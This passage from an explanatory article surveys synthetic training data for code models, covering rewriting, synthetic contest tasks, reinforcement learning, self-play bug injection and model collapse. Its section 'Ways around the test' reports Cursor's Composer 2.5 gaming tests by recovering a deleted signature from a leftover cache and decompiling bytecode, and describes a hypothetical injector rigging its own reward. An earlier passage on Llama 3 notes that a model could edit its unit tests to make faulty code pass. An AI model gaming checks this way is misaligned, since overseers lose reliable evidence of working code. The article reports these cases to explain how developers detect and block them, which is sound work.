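In a smaller test on Python, Gupta and colleagues replaced gpt-oss-20b with Google's 4-billion-parameter gemma-3-4b-it as the rewriter. Scores rose from 34.1% to 38.4% on HumanEval and from 5.6% to 63.0% on MBPP, even though three judge models had rated the larger rewriter's code as more correct. The smaller rewriter kept more of the original names, which accounts for much of the difference on MBPP. The larger rewriter's data gave slightly better results on inferring a function's input. These results suggest that a larger rewriter brought no clear benefit, probably because the human file already supplied the algorithm.

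Research on general text has had similar results. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on web text, rephrased web text, generated textbooks and mixtures of these. Text rephrased by an 8-billion-parameter model was better training data than text rephrased by a 3-billion-parameter one, but rephrasing with a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further gain.

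Kang and colleagues' results also support mixing rephrased text with web text. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text, but a mixture with one third rephrased text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at large data budgets. Generated textbooks on their own did notably worse than web text. The study measured how well models predicted English text, with code and mathematics left out, so its best ratio of about 30% rephrased text may not hold for code. Its fitted curves also suggest that larger models tolerate less synthetic text.

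### Contest problems without human problems

Rewriting depends on a supply of human files. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, a project of Tsinghua University and Microsoft, tested whether a model can learn contest programming from tasks, solutions and tests that are all synthetic. The work goes as follows:

1. GPT-4o lists the algorithms, data structures and other features in 10,000 human contest entries and expands the lists. The Decoder's *Microsoft-Tsinghua team trains 7B coding model that beats 14B rivals* reports that the algorithm entries grew from 27,400 to nearly 177,000.
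2. OpenAI's o3-mini combines compatible features into a new problem.
3. DeepSeek-R1-0528 writes test inputs. It and a large Qwen3 model write eight solutions between them.
4. All eight solutions run on each input, and the most common output becomes the expected answer.
5. Half of the tests select the best solution, with harder tests counting for more. The solution must also do well on the other half.

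GPT-5 then attempts each problem, and the researchers drop the ones where it passes no tests, about 37% of the total. Human material contributes to the data only through the list of features and what the teacher models learned in their own training.

The vote in step 4 gave the right output 94.7% of the time on human contest problems with known answers, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the solvers share. When people checked 150 of the synthetic tasks, 12.7% of the selected solutions were wrong. With 64,000 tasks, a student trained on selected solutions still scored higher on LiveCodeBench (53.4%) than one trained on unchecked solutions (47.0%).

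The student, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, scored 17.5% on version 5 of LiveCodeBench before fine-tuning and 43.7% after fine-tuning on 32,000 tasks with one solution each. The Decoder reports that it reached 51.3% with 64,000 tasks, 57.2% with 128,000 and 62.7% with 192,000. The last step used only 50% more tasks but added 5.5 points, so the gains had not flattened out. However, scores vary between the experiments. The main results give 60.3% for the largest set, which Wu and colleagues round to 200,000 tasks, and a separate test with 32,000 tasks reached only 35.9%, so the trend is more informative than any single score.

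For the same amount of training, adding tasks helped more than adding solutions per task. A set of 64,000 tasks with one solution each worked better than 16,000 with four each, which worked better than 8,000 with eight each. An additional solution to the same task mostly repeats what the model learned from the first, while a new task may need a different algorithm. Using more hard problems also helped. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained on twice as many hard problems as easy ones with a model trained on the reverse. The model with more hard problems scored 6 points higher on average, although the checks on its solutions were loose.

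This explains a comparison with OpenCodeReasoning, a large dataset of model-written solutions to human contest problems. Wu and colleagues trained the same student on each dataset and describe the comparison as matched for tokens:

| Training data | One attempt | Eight attempts | Hard problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28,000 human problems, about 26 solutions each | 53.6% | 69.0% | 21.8% |
| 25,000 synthetic problems, 8 solutions each | 52.5% | 74.9% | 27.7% |
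| 200,000 synthetic problems, 1 solution each | 60.3% | 77.0% | 37.8% |

With a similar number of problems, synthetic problems were about as good for training as human-written ones overall, and better for learning to solve hard problems. Their clearest advantage is that developers can make more of them. Human contest problems are limited in number, so developers who use them have to generate more solutions to each one. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes training a compact model on 1.2 million worked solutions that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote for 22,000 selected problems, or about 55 solutions per problem.

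The teacher's strength made a large difference here, unlike in rewriting. When Wu and colleagues used a single open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for every step, 32,000 tasks raised the student's score from 17.5% to 27.7%, compared with 35.9% with the original teachers. The form of the solution mattered even more. Solutions with long written-out reasoning raised the student's score to 60.3%, while short solutions to the same 200,000 tasks, from a different teacher, raised it to 43.1%. A new contest problem doesn't come with an algorithm, so the teacher has to find one, and the student learns from the reasoning that led to it.

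### Human and model solutions to the same problems

Researchers have to keep the problems fixed to test whether a teacher model's solutions are better than people's. Kuang, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Effectiveness of Training Data Optimization for LLM-based Code Generation*, which compares five ways to improve a training set. Four of these altered, removed, selected or reformatted the human solutions. In the fifth, Gemini 2.0 Flash had up to five attempts at each problem, and a solution that passed the tests replaced the human one. If all five attempts failed, the human solution stayed.

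The researchers fine-tuned four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on each version. On average, the teacher's solutions raised pass@1 from 8.8% to 14.2% on APPS and from 6.4% to 11.1% on CodeContests, two sets of contest problems, and from 39.0% to 43.7% on MBPP. No other method raised a score by more than 3 points on any benchmark. Kuang and colleagues report the first two gains as relative improvements of 61% and 74%, which sound large because the starting scores were so low. The CodeContests test set has only 122 problems, so the gain there amounts to about six more solved. The models' code also became harder to maintain, according to an index based on length and complexity.

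Gureja and colleagues found a much smaller difference. A 7-billion-parameter Cohere model trained on synthetic solutions came within 1 point of the same model trained on human solutions, which covered a broader range. The two results are compatible if a teacher's solutions help mainly through their form. Kuang and colleagues suggest that small models learn more easily from the teacher's solutions, and a larger model may benefit less from this. Gureja and colleagues also included 70,000 examples from public contest datasets in every training set, which could have narrowed the gap.

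### Can a student pass its teacher?

Even if all of this is true, distillation may do nothing to advance the best models. The best model has no stronger teacher, and by the data processing argument, a student that learns only from a teacher's output can't gain information the teacher lacked.

Most of the experiments fit this objection, because they use small students and much larger teachers. On DevEval, the best of IBM's students won 8% of its comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while gpt-oss-20b, which had written the student's training data, won 39%. The student came closer on TraceEval, which tests whether a model can predict an execution trace. It scored 15.4 on a measure of overlap with the real trace, and gpt-oss-20b scored 17.0 at its medium reasoning setting. But Gupta and colleagues had built the benchmark from tasks on which gpt-oss-20b and one other model did especially badly,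 which lowers the teacher's score.

Phi-1 narrowly outscored GPT-3.5, the model that wrote its textbooks and exercises, on HumanEval, a test of short functions. Phi-1 scored 50.6%, and a table in *Dr. Boot* (2025) lists GPT-3.5 at 47%, a difference of about six problems out of 164. GPT-4, which helped select phi-1's web data, scored much higher, at 67%.

A student can outperform its teacher by a wider margin if something other than the teacher, such as tests, improves the data. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 40% of the time and gets five attempts at each, as in the experiment by Kuang and colleagues. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds on 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% of these problems. Tests identify the successful attempts, so the training set contains correct solutions to 92% of the problems, although the teacher would score only 40% with one attempt. A student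 that learned to solve new problems of this kind more than 40% of the time would outperform its teacher on them.

A majority vote among several teacher models can also correct individual errors. If three teachers each give the right output 70% of the time and make independent errors, at least two are right 78% of the time. Voting doesn't help when all three make the same error.

The objection applies less to rewriting, because the student learns from human algorithms as well as from the teacher's edits. In IBM's Python test, the student scored 32.9% on HumanEval and 57.7% on MBPP when the rewriter was gemma-3-1b-it, which has a third of the student's parameters. It scored 29.9% and 53.4% when trained on the same number of tokens from the better-quality human files alone. These are small gains from a single comparison, but they suggest that the rewriter doesn't have to be much larger than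 the student. If so, a company could use its best current model to rewrite human code for the next one. Gupta and colleagues note that the developers of Kimi K2, a large open model, rewrote low-quality documents for its training, but this doesn't show how much the rewriting contributed.

In the X-Coder experiments, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model that already reasons at length, on teacher models' solutions to 200,000 synthetic tasks. When its answers were limited to about 32,000 tokens, fine-tuning raised its LiveCodeBench score from 39.7% to 63.0%. With a limit of about 80,000 tokens, the score barely changed, from 63.1% to 63.2%. The solutions had probably taught the model to finish sooner without enabling it to solve more problems. Reinforcement learning on the synthetic tests then raised the score to 67.3%.

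## A model's own code, checked by running it

The last gain in the X-Coder experiments came from programs that the student model wrote itself during reinforcement learning. Other models had written the tasks and tests, but the student had no solutions to copy. The strongest models never have a better teacher to copy, but their developers can still have them attempt a task several times, run each attempt and train on the results.

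### Two ways to use a test result

Take the `common` task again, with a test suite that includes the case where both lists are [6, 8, 1]. Suppose the model writes one of three programs:

- the correct one, 25% of the time
- the one that turns the sorted list back into a set, 50% of the time
- one that never sorts, 25% of the time

It makes eight attempts, and the mix of results happens to match these probabilities. Two are correct and pass. The other six fail, four because of the set bug and two because their output is unsorted.

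One procedure, often called rejection sampling, discards the six failures and fine-tunes the model on the two programs that passed. Training raises the probability of the correct program, and the other two become less likely only because probabilities must add up to 1.

Reinforcement learning keeps all eight attempts. Their average score is 0.25, so each passing program gets a weight of 0.75 and each failing one gets a weight of −0.25.

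We can compare them by giving each program a single score that determines its probability. The table shows how the first update changes these scores, before multiplying by the size of the training step.

| Program | Fine-tuning on passes | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning if all six failures have the set bug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Set bug | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
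| Unsorted | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

When the failures match the model's own probabilities, the two updates are identical. They differ when chance produces an unusual batch, as in the last column. Fine-tuning ignores the failures and makes the same update as before, while reinforcement learning pushes harder against the mistake that occurred. Over many batches these differences average out, so at the start of training the failures mainly make the update less dependent on luck. (A real model writes programs token by token, so an update for one program also affects others that share code with it.)

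Fine-tuning usually makes many updates on a fixed set of programs, and the model may memorise their variable names and layout. In reinforcement learning, the updated model writes new attempts as training continues, so the data is on-policy and the corrections address its current mistakes.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also weight tasks differently. If seven of eight attempts pass on an easy task and one of eight passes on a hard task, fine-tuning gets seven examples from the easy task and one from the hard one. In reinforcement learning, each of the seven easy passes has a weight of 0.125 and the single hard pass has a weight of 0.875, so both tasks get the same total. A developer who prefers fine-tuning can get a similar effect by limiting the number of examples per task.

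### Partial credit from compilers and language servers

With a pass-or-fail result, a program that misses one edge case gets the same reward as one that doesn't run. If all eight attempts fail, neither procedure teaches the model anything. Other programming tools can provide a more gradual signal. One is the language server, the program that underlines errors in a code editor and finds where a function is defined.

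Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes a reward for each step an agent takes. After step t, D is the number of errors and warnings, S rates the safety of the planned edit from 0 to 1, and A rates from 0 to 1 how confidently the tool has located the code that the agent referred to. These combine into

Φ_t = −w_D D_t + w_S S_t + w_A A_t,

where each w is a fixed weight. In the simplest version, the reward for a step is Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}, minus a penalty if the tool reports an error. In Zhang's example the weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A step removes three errors, raises S from 0 to 1 and raises A by 0.24, which earns 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.024 = 1.924.

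Because each reward is a difference, the rewards for a session add up to the final value of Φ minus the initial one, apart from penalties. An agent that introduces an error and then removes it gains nothing. Zhang also proves that a step never earns a negative reward if it makes none of the three measures worse and causes no tool error. These properties don't show that a model trained this way writes better programs. The faulty `common` produces no errors or warnings, and in other code an agent could remove many errors and warnings by deleting the lines they refer to. Zhang therefore intends the signal to supplement a reward for completing the task.

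### What happened with Llama 3

To avoid paying professional developers for feedback, Meta had the 7-billion-parameter version of *Code Llama* (2023) write unit tests and ten Python solutions for each question. Meta then ran the solutions against the tests and used the results to choose training examples. For the same compute, this worked better than having the 34-billion-parameter version write fewer solutions.

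*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training Meta's largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own output didn't help and sometimes made it worse. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models had improved significantly on data from a larger model, but the largest had no such model to learn from. Meta then added execution feedback as a "source of truth". When a program failed a unit test, Meta showed the model the failure and had it revise the program. After each round of training, the improved model generated the next round's data. A failed program followed by a successful repair can also be a training example.

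The finding comes from early internal experiments reported without scores, so it's impossible to tell how much unchecked data hurt the model or how much of that loss execution feedback recovered. The feedback was only partly independent, because the model could change its unit tests as well as its code. With `common`, it could have made the faulty program pass by changing the expected answer from [1, 6, 8] to [8, 1, 6].

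The finding does not always hold. The small Qwen model in the experiments by Alemohammad and colleagues improved modestly when trained on its own unchecked text. But the data processing argument gives reason to expect the Llama 3 result, and a more recent comparison of training methods, described below, also supports it.

### Models that write their own tasks

Both procedures need tasks with tests, and a model that already solves nearly all of the tasks has little left to learn from them. Researchers have therefore tried having the model write the tasks too.

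Absolute Zero, a method that Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, uses no human material beyond the Python interpreter and whatever the starting model learned from human text. Wei, Sun and colleagues describe it in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) as one model that proposes coding tasks to maximise its own learning and then solves them. They doubt that so little human material is enough for software engineering. They argue that a person with only an interpreter could learn every detail of Python but not the much greater body of knowledge in real codebases, because that knowledge doesn't follow from the rules of the language.

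SWE-smith, also from 2025, starts from real Python repositories, with code and tests written by people. It sets up the repositories so that their tests can run, inserts bugs and writes an issue report for each one. This produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on a teacher model's solutions to more than 6,500 such tasks. Its score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public problems, rose from 27.7% to 30.8%. On TerminalBench, which tests work in a command line, its score fell from 11.0% to 9.8%, a drop small enough to be chance. The gain on SWE-bench Pro may be due as much to the teacher as to the tasks.

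In SWE-smith, the bugs stay the same however much the model improves. Wei and colleagues designed Self-play SWE-RL, or SSR, so that one model both creates bugs and repairs them:

1. In its injector role, the model explores a repository, works out how to run the tests and writes a change that breaks something.
2. It removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug.
3. Automatic checks confirm that enough tests passed before the change and fail after it. They also restore one file at a time to make sure that every changed file contributes to the bug.
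4. In its solver role, the same model receives the broken repository and the tests it had removed, which are its only description of the bug.
5. It typically makes eight attempts. Each scores +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

A failed attempt can become a new task. If the solver repairs the sorting in `common` but drops the step that removes repeats, its broken version becomes the next code to repair. Wei and colleagues allow only one such round, because the bugs from further rounds would increasingly resemble existing ones.

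The injector's reward depends on s, the fraction of attempts that solve the bug. An invalid bug scores −1. A valid bug scores −0.8 if every attempt solves it or none does, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise, so a bug solved once in eight attempts scores 0.775 and one solved four times scores 0.1. This should keep the bugs difficult but solvable, though a reward for validity alone worked almost as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that the success rate from a few attempts is too noisy to learn from.

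The kind of bug mattered more. When the instructions only asked for a bug, the model made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Deleting substantial pieces of code produced better training tasks, and combining deletions with reversing old changes from the repository's history worked best.

Wei and colleagues started with a version of Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. SSR training raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training, it also did better than a copy trained on human issue reports and tests from the same software environments. The benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, which SSR's training tasks did not, so the model had learned more than the format of its own tasks.

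The "superintelligent" in the title is an aspiration, and SSR still depends on a good deal of human work. People wrote the repositories and their history, and installed the software the repositories need. SSR doesn't give the model the location of the tests, but its checks require the test files to exist in the original repository, so the standard of correct behaviour still comes largely from programmers.

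*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results of the 2026 successors in a direct comparison. After each round, a second model reads records of the agent's work and summarises its recurring mistakes and successful methods. The agent uses these summaries to write tasks that target its weaknesses. The system then works out how training on each valid task would change the model's weights, and favours tasks that would move them in the same direction as training on a trusted set of problems. The repositories, the trusted problems and the starting model all come from outside the system.

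Xiao and colleagues adapted several earlier methods to the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, which initially scored 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Each method generated 12,000 tasks per round.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-Zero (majority vote as reward) | 43.2% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Absolute Zero | 44.2% | 45.0% | 44.4% |
| SSR | 44.2% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| Socratic-SWE | 46.2% | 48.4% | 50.4% |

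R-Zero, which rewards the model for agreeing with its own most common answer, ended slightly below where it started. This comparison supports the Llama 3 finding, although the methods also differ in other ways. The smaller differences mean little. Absolute Zero's decline in the third round was three tasks out of 500, and Wei and colleagues put the standard error of a comparison on this benchmark at about 2 points. Socratic-SWE's lead of 3.4 points over SSR is less than two standard errors, but Socratic-SWE also led on the other three benchmarks.

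The gains nearly stopped in later rounds. Socratic-SWE gained 1.2 points in the fourth round and 0.4 in the fifth, finishing at 52.0%, and SSR finished at 48.0%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the fixed set of repositories, which offered fewer new weaknesses to work on each round. If they are right, a model that writes its own tasks still needs a continuing supply of outside code.

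### Why Cursor made more synthetic tasks

Cursor has a large stock of usage data and trains its Composer models on live users' responses. Yet according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the version released in May 2026 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Cursor explains that the model began to solve most of its training problems during reinforcement learning, so the company selected and created harder tasks as training went on.

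One kind of task resembles SSR's deletions. An agent receives a codebase with many tests and removes a feature while keeping the rest working. Composer must then rebuild the feature, and the tests for it determine the reward. Cursor describes these tasks as grounded in real codebases, so here too people supplied the underlying software.

Cursor also changed how the model learns from individual mistakes. A session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one call to a tool that doesn't exist barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. The model might give the missing tool a probability of 60% without the hint and 5% with it. The model with the hint acts as the teacher, and training moves the probabilities the model gives without the hint towards the teacher's, for that turn only. The teacher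 and student are the same model, so the new information comes from the hint, which identifies the wrong decision and suggests an alternative. Neither is clear from the final reward.

Composer 2 and 2.5 both started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, so any difference between them comes from Cursor's work. But Cursor also increased the scale of training and changed its methods, and it does not report how much each change contributed. The 25-fold increase in synthetic tasks shows that a company with plenty of usage data still considered them worth a large investment.

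### Ways around the test

A weak test lets some wrong programs into a fine-tuning set, and reinforcement learning can make this worse. If one attempt in a hundred passes the tests by a trick, it receives the same reward as a correct solution, so training makes the trick more common.

Cursor found that Composer 2.5 became better at such workarounds as it improved. In one task, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring agents. SSR blocks two simpler workarounds by deleting the repository's history before the solver starts and restoring the original test files before scoring.

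A model that writes its own tasks could also exploit the reward for writing them. Wei and colleagues point out that an injector could add code that fails at random 80% of the time, then make the whole codebase unreadable so that the solver couldn't find it. About one attempt in five would pass whatever the solver did, which is close to the success rate that gives the injector its highest reward, but the solver would learn nothing. They call this a theoretical risk and recommend basing tasks on varied real code and stopping self-play before the injector finds such strategies. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) warns more generally that checks written by the model being updated can approve bad updates with confidence, and adds that external audits make such checks more reliable.

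### Tasks that every attempt fails

Sampling can't provide a good example if the model never produces one. At a success rate of 1%, eight attempts include at least one success only 7.7% of the time (1 − 0.99⁸).

Liang and colleagues measured how often this happens in self-play on repositories. They examined 63 groups, each made up of a model's four attempts at one generated task. All four attempts failed in 47 groups and all four passed in 3, so only 13 groups had both passes and failures for reinforcement learning to compare. Some of the 47 tasks may have been solvable, since a model that solves a task 20% of the time fails four times in a row with probability 0.8⁴ = 41%. More attempts would have produced a pass on some of them, but would have taken more compute.

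A stronger Qwen model, acting as a teacher, solved 17 of the 47 tasks at least once in four attempts. After brief training on its solutions, the student began to solve three of five previously failed tasks some of the time, which is enough for reinforcement learning to work.

SWE-growth turns this into a repeated procedure. The student first trains on the teacher's solutions to tasks it always fails, then uses reinforcement learning on tasks where it sometimes succeeds but the teacher does better. The student's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 31.7%. Self-play without a teacher reached 29.1%, and self-play with the teacher's solutions but without selecting tasks carefully reached 29.9%.

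The best model has no stronger teacher, but it might still improve by learning from a model of similar strength. Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher that solved 192 of the 731 benchmark problems, slightly fewer than the student's 199. On the 688 problems that all the models completed, the number the student solved rose from 195 to 208. The gain could be partly luck, but two models of similar strength could plausibly teach each other something if they fail on different tasks.

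### What tests don't measure

Tests show whether a program behaves correctly on certain inputs, but little about whether its documentation is clear or its explanation makes sense. For such skills, Meta's Llama 3 team generated about 1.2 million examples with a separate procedure that doesn't rely on execution. Cursor applied its hints to coding style and communication, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 was also rewarded for brief and elegant output. Rewards for elegance depend on human taste or on another model's judgement.

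Tests also don't show whether a generated bug resembles a real one. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to create and repair bugs in short Python programs. They tested it on bugs from four sources: human programmers, people editing a model's faulty code, and the unedited errors of two models. During ordinary self-play, the repair rate rose at first and later fell, especially on bugs people had written or edited. The model was practising on difficult bugs that programmers rarely make.

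Choi and colleagues then added 900 reference bugs from the same four sources. They mixed these into the repair training and rewarded the model for generating similar bugs. The average repair rate was 25.8% before training, 29.1% after ordinary self-play and 36.1% with the reference bugs. Most of the improvement over ordinary self-play was on the two models' errors, where repair rates rose from 8.7% and 12.6% to 21.3% each. On human-written bugs the rate rose from 63.7% to 65.0%, fewer than two more repairs across 127 tasks. The reference bugs and the test bugs came from the same sources, so some of the overall gain is probably due to familiarity. But Choi and colleagues saw gains with as few as 50 reference bugs, so even a small number of realistic bugs can help.

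### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. The argument for the second view is that neither procedure can reward a program the model never writes. Codex solved more than twice as many HumanEval problems with 100 attempts as with one, so a model's single-attempt score could more than double without any new ability.

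The opposing argument is that programs consist of steps, which a model can learn from different tasks. Suppose a repair needs five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently. It completes the repair once in 100,000 attempts on average. If training on easier tasks raises its success rate on each step to 60%, it completes the repair 0.6⁵ = 7.8% of the time. In a hundred attempts, the model would almost certainly never succeed before training and almost certainly succeed at least once afterwards. The model could have written the repair before training, but too rarely for a developer to find it by sampling.

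With two steps instead of five, the success rate would rise from 1% to 36%. Even before training, the model would have found the repair 63% of the time if given a hundred attempts, so the improvement looks more like greater reliability than a new ability. The dispute is therefore partly about how many attempts to allow when deciding what a model could already do.

Liang and colleagues offer some evidence of new ability. After one round with the stronger teacher, the student solved 20 benchmark problems that neither it nor the teacher had solved before. But on a slightly larger set of problems, the student gained 65 successes and lost 44. It is unlikely to have lost the ability to solve 44 problems, so much of this turnover is probably due to chance. The untrained student might have solved a similar number of new problems if it had tried again. If both models had failed on 350 problems and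 the student had a 6% chance of solving each, it would have solved about 21 of them on a second run.

A better test would give the untrained model hundreds of attempts at each newly solved problem. The main results for SSR can't settle the question either, because Wei and colleagues allowed only one attempt per problem.

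## Unchecked generated code returning to the training set

In rejection sampling and self-play, a computer runs every program before the model learns from it. Companies rarely do this for pre-training data, because they can't easily install the right libraries and run the tests for each of the millions of files they collect from GitHub. If earlier models wrote some of those files, their bugs enter the training set too. The next model may then reproduce those bugs in code that also ends up on GitHub. Each generation of models could then be worse than the last, which researchers call model collapse.

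### What counts as collapse

The idea of model collapse goes back to *The Curse of Recursion* by Shumailov and colleagues (2023). According to Song and colleagues' summary, Shumailov's team repeatedly trained generative models, including the language model OPT, on the output of earlier versions. Errors built up from one version to the next, and rare events eventually disappeared for good. Researchers have since used the term for several kinds of damage, and an experiment can show one without the others.

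One effect of training on unchecked generated code is the loss of rare cases. Suppose one program in 10,000 uses a certain library, and a model copies the frequencies in its training data exactly. If the model writes 5,000 programs to train its successor, there is a 61% chance that none of them uses the library, in which case the successor will never use it. Even if one or two do, the library can disappear in a later round, and the chance that it is gone after five rounds is about 86%. A library used in one program in 100 is almost certain to survive all five. Average performance can therefore look stable at first, as Ott (2025) points out in *Context Collapse*.

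Variety can also shrink among common solutions. Xie and Hu explain that a model trained only on its own output for long enough ends up producing a single outcome, and that each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. With 5,000 programs per round, chance alone would take thousands of rounds to eliminate one of two equally common solutions. A sampling temperature below 1 can do this much faster, because the model then picks its most likely options even more often than its own probabilities imply. If two options have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the second makes up only 6% of the output at a temperature of 0.8, and about 0.1% after five rounds of training on such output.

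In their study of models that learn from one another, Wu and colleagues adopt a third use of the term, to mean a much larger error than the same amount of human data would give. A model can meet this definition without getting worse over time.

### Replacing human data or adding to it

In the most extreme experiments, each model's output replaces all the data the model learned from. The usual reply is that nobody needs to delete the human data. Wu and colleagues list proofs, including one by Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), that mixing human and generated data limits the damage in several kinds of statistical model.

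To see why, suppose a toy model has only one thing to learn, the average length of a function, and every batch of data contains the same number of functions. Let E be the expected squared error of an estimate from one batch of human-written functions.

If each batch replaces the previous one, the second model estimates the first model's average instead of the true average. It inherits the first model's error, E, and adds a new error of the same size. By the tenth model the error is 10E, and it grows without limit as more models are trained.

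If each new batch is added to the old ones, the tenth model trains on one human batch and nine generated ones. The second batch makes up half of the data when it arrives, so its random error is halved and it adds only E/4 to the squared error. The third adds E/9, and so on. The total is 1.55E for the tenth model and never exceeds 1.65E. Ott shows that replacing the old data can also be safe if the amount of data grows fast enough. In this example, making each batch twice as large as the last keeps the error below 2E.

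Keeping the human data stops the error from growing without limit, but it doesn't make unchecked generated code useful. Ten batches of human functions would have given an error of 0.1E, about a fifteenth of the tenth model's error. Even training on the one human batch and ignoring the nine generated ones would have done better, with an error of E.

Mixing fresh human data into every batch also helps. The error stays below 1.33E if half of each batch is human, but can reach about 10E if only 5% is. At 5%, the human data makes little difference over the first five models, with the error reaching 4.1E instead of 5E.

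### Five rounds of training without human code

Song and colleagues tested the replacement case on four open code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a review policy selected 5,000 of those programs, and the model trained on them for 3,000 steps. The next round started from the updated model.

There were five main policies for selecting programs for training. One used the first 5,000 programs without review. Two used independent checks, one accepting any program that Python could compile and the other requiring at least 50 tokens and limiting repetition. In the two self-checks, the model wrote 20,000 programs and kept a quarter of them. In one, it kept the programs that were most predictable to it. In the other, it rated each program by how much higher a probability it gave the word "good" than the word "bad".

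The table gives the results on HumanEval+ after the fifth round.

| Model | Before | No review | Compile check | Length and repetition check | Predictability self-check | Good-or-bad self-check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
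| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 11.0% | 13.4% | 15.9% |

Every model ended far below its starting score under every policy, and scores fell most on harder problems. The Qwen model solved 23.8% of the LiveCodeBench problems at the start, 3.3% after one round without review and none after five.

No policy was best in every case. On HumanEval+, the good-or-bad self-check did best for three models, and the compile check did best for Code Llama. For StarCoder2, skipping review worked better than either independent check. On MBPP+, skipping review gave the best result for two of the four models.

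Many of these differences are too small to interpret. For the Qwen model, the compile check led to 16 solved problems out of 164, and the better self-check led to 20. Song and colleagues say they drew 200 attempts per problem, but all their HumanEval+ scores correspond to whole numbers of problems, as they would with a single attempt at each. The ranking of the methods also changes between rounds. After the first round, the Qwen model scored 26.2% without review and 12.2% with the compile check. After the fourth, it scored 12.8% without review, 13.4% with the compile check, and 8.5% with the self-check that eventually came out ahead.

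In another test, Song and colleagues reversed some of the compile check's decisions at random. The Qwen model kept 23% of its original HumanEval score with the check intact, 4% with 5% of decisions reversed, and 26% with 20% reversed. More noise should not help, so the result of a single run evidently depends a good deal on luck. Luck could explain the ranking of the policies, but the overall decline is much too large and consistent for that.

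### What caused the fall

The independent checks in this experiment were weak. They covered compilation, length and repetition, but not whether a program did what the prompt asked. The experiment therefore gives no reason to doubt the results of training on programs that have passed good tests.

Even the evidence that the compile check produced working code is weaker than it looks. Song and colleagues ran 500 programs from each of several rounds. After one round, 88.2% of programs passed their looser standard with the check, compared with 55.4% without review. But that standard also counts programs that stopped because a library was missing, which leaves the code after the failed import untested. Only 12.0% of programs with the check and 6.2% of those without review ran without an error.

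It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from repeated training on generated code. Without review, between 64% and 81% of the total HumanEval+ loss came in the first round for three of the four models, before errors could build up over generations. Sampling chance can't be the main cause, because with 5,000 programs per round, a feature found in half of all programs would typically drift by less than two percentage points in five rounds. Xie and Hu name two other sources of error, the limits of what a model can represent and the limits of the training procedure. Training for 3,000 steps on only 5,000 programs could easily damage a model, whether people or models wrote the programs.

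The experiment didn't include a copy of each model trained in the same way on 5,000 human programs. If those copies had declined just as much, the cause would be the narrow fine-tuning. This is a real possibility, because Alemohammad and colleagues found that even ordinary public text made their small Qwen model steadily worse at HumanEval. Wu and colleagues' definition of collapse requires a comparison with human data, so the experiment can't establish collapse by that definition.

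The main experiment used no human programs, but Song and colleagues also tried making 5% of the training data fresh and verified. That run kept 18% of its original score, compared with 25% for a run with filtering but no fresh data and 36% for a run with neither. The toy example suggests that 5% is too little to matter much over five rounds, and the apparent harm may again be noise. A run with half human data would better test the proposal to mix human and generated data.

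A second experiment replaced the data for longer and used a different measure. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 50,000 Python samples, then had it continue short extracts to produce an equally large training set for the next generation. They repeated this ten times and used the initial fine-tuned model to measure the perplexity of each generation's output, or how hard the text was for that model to predict. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

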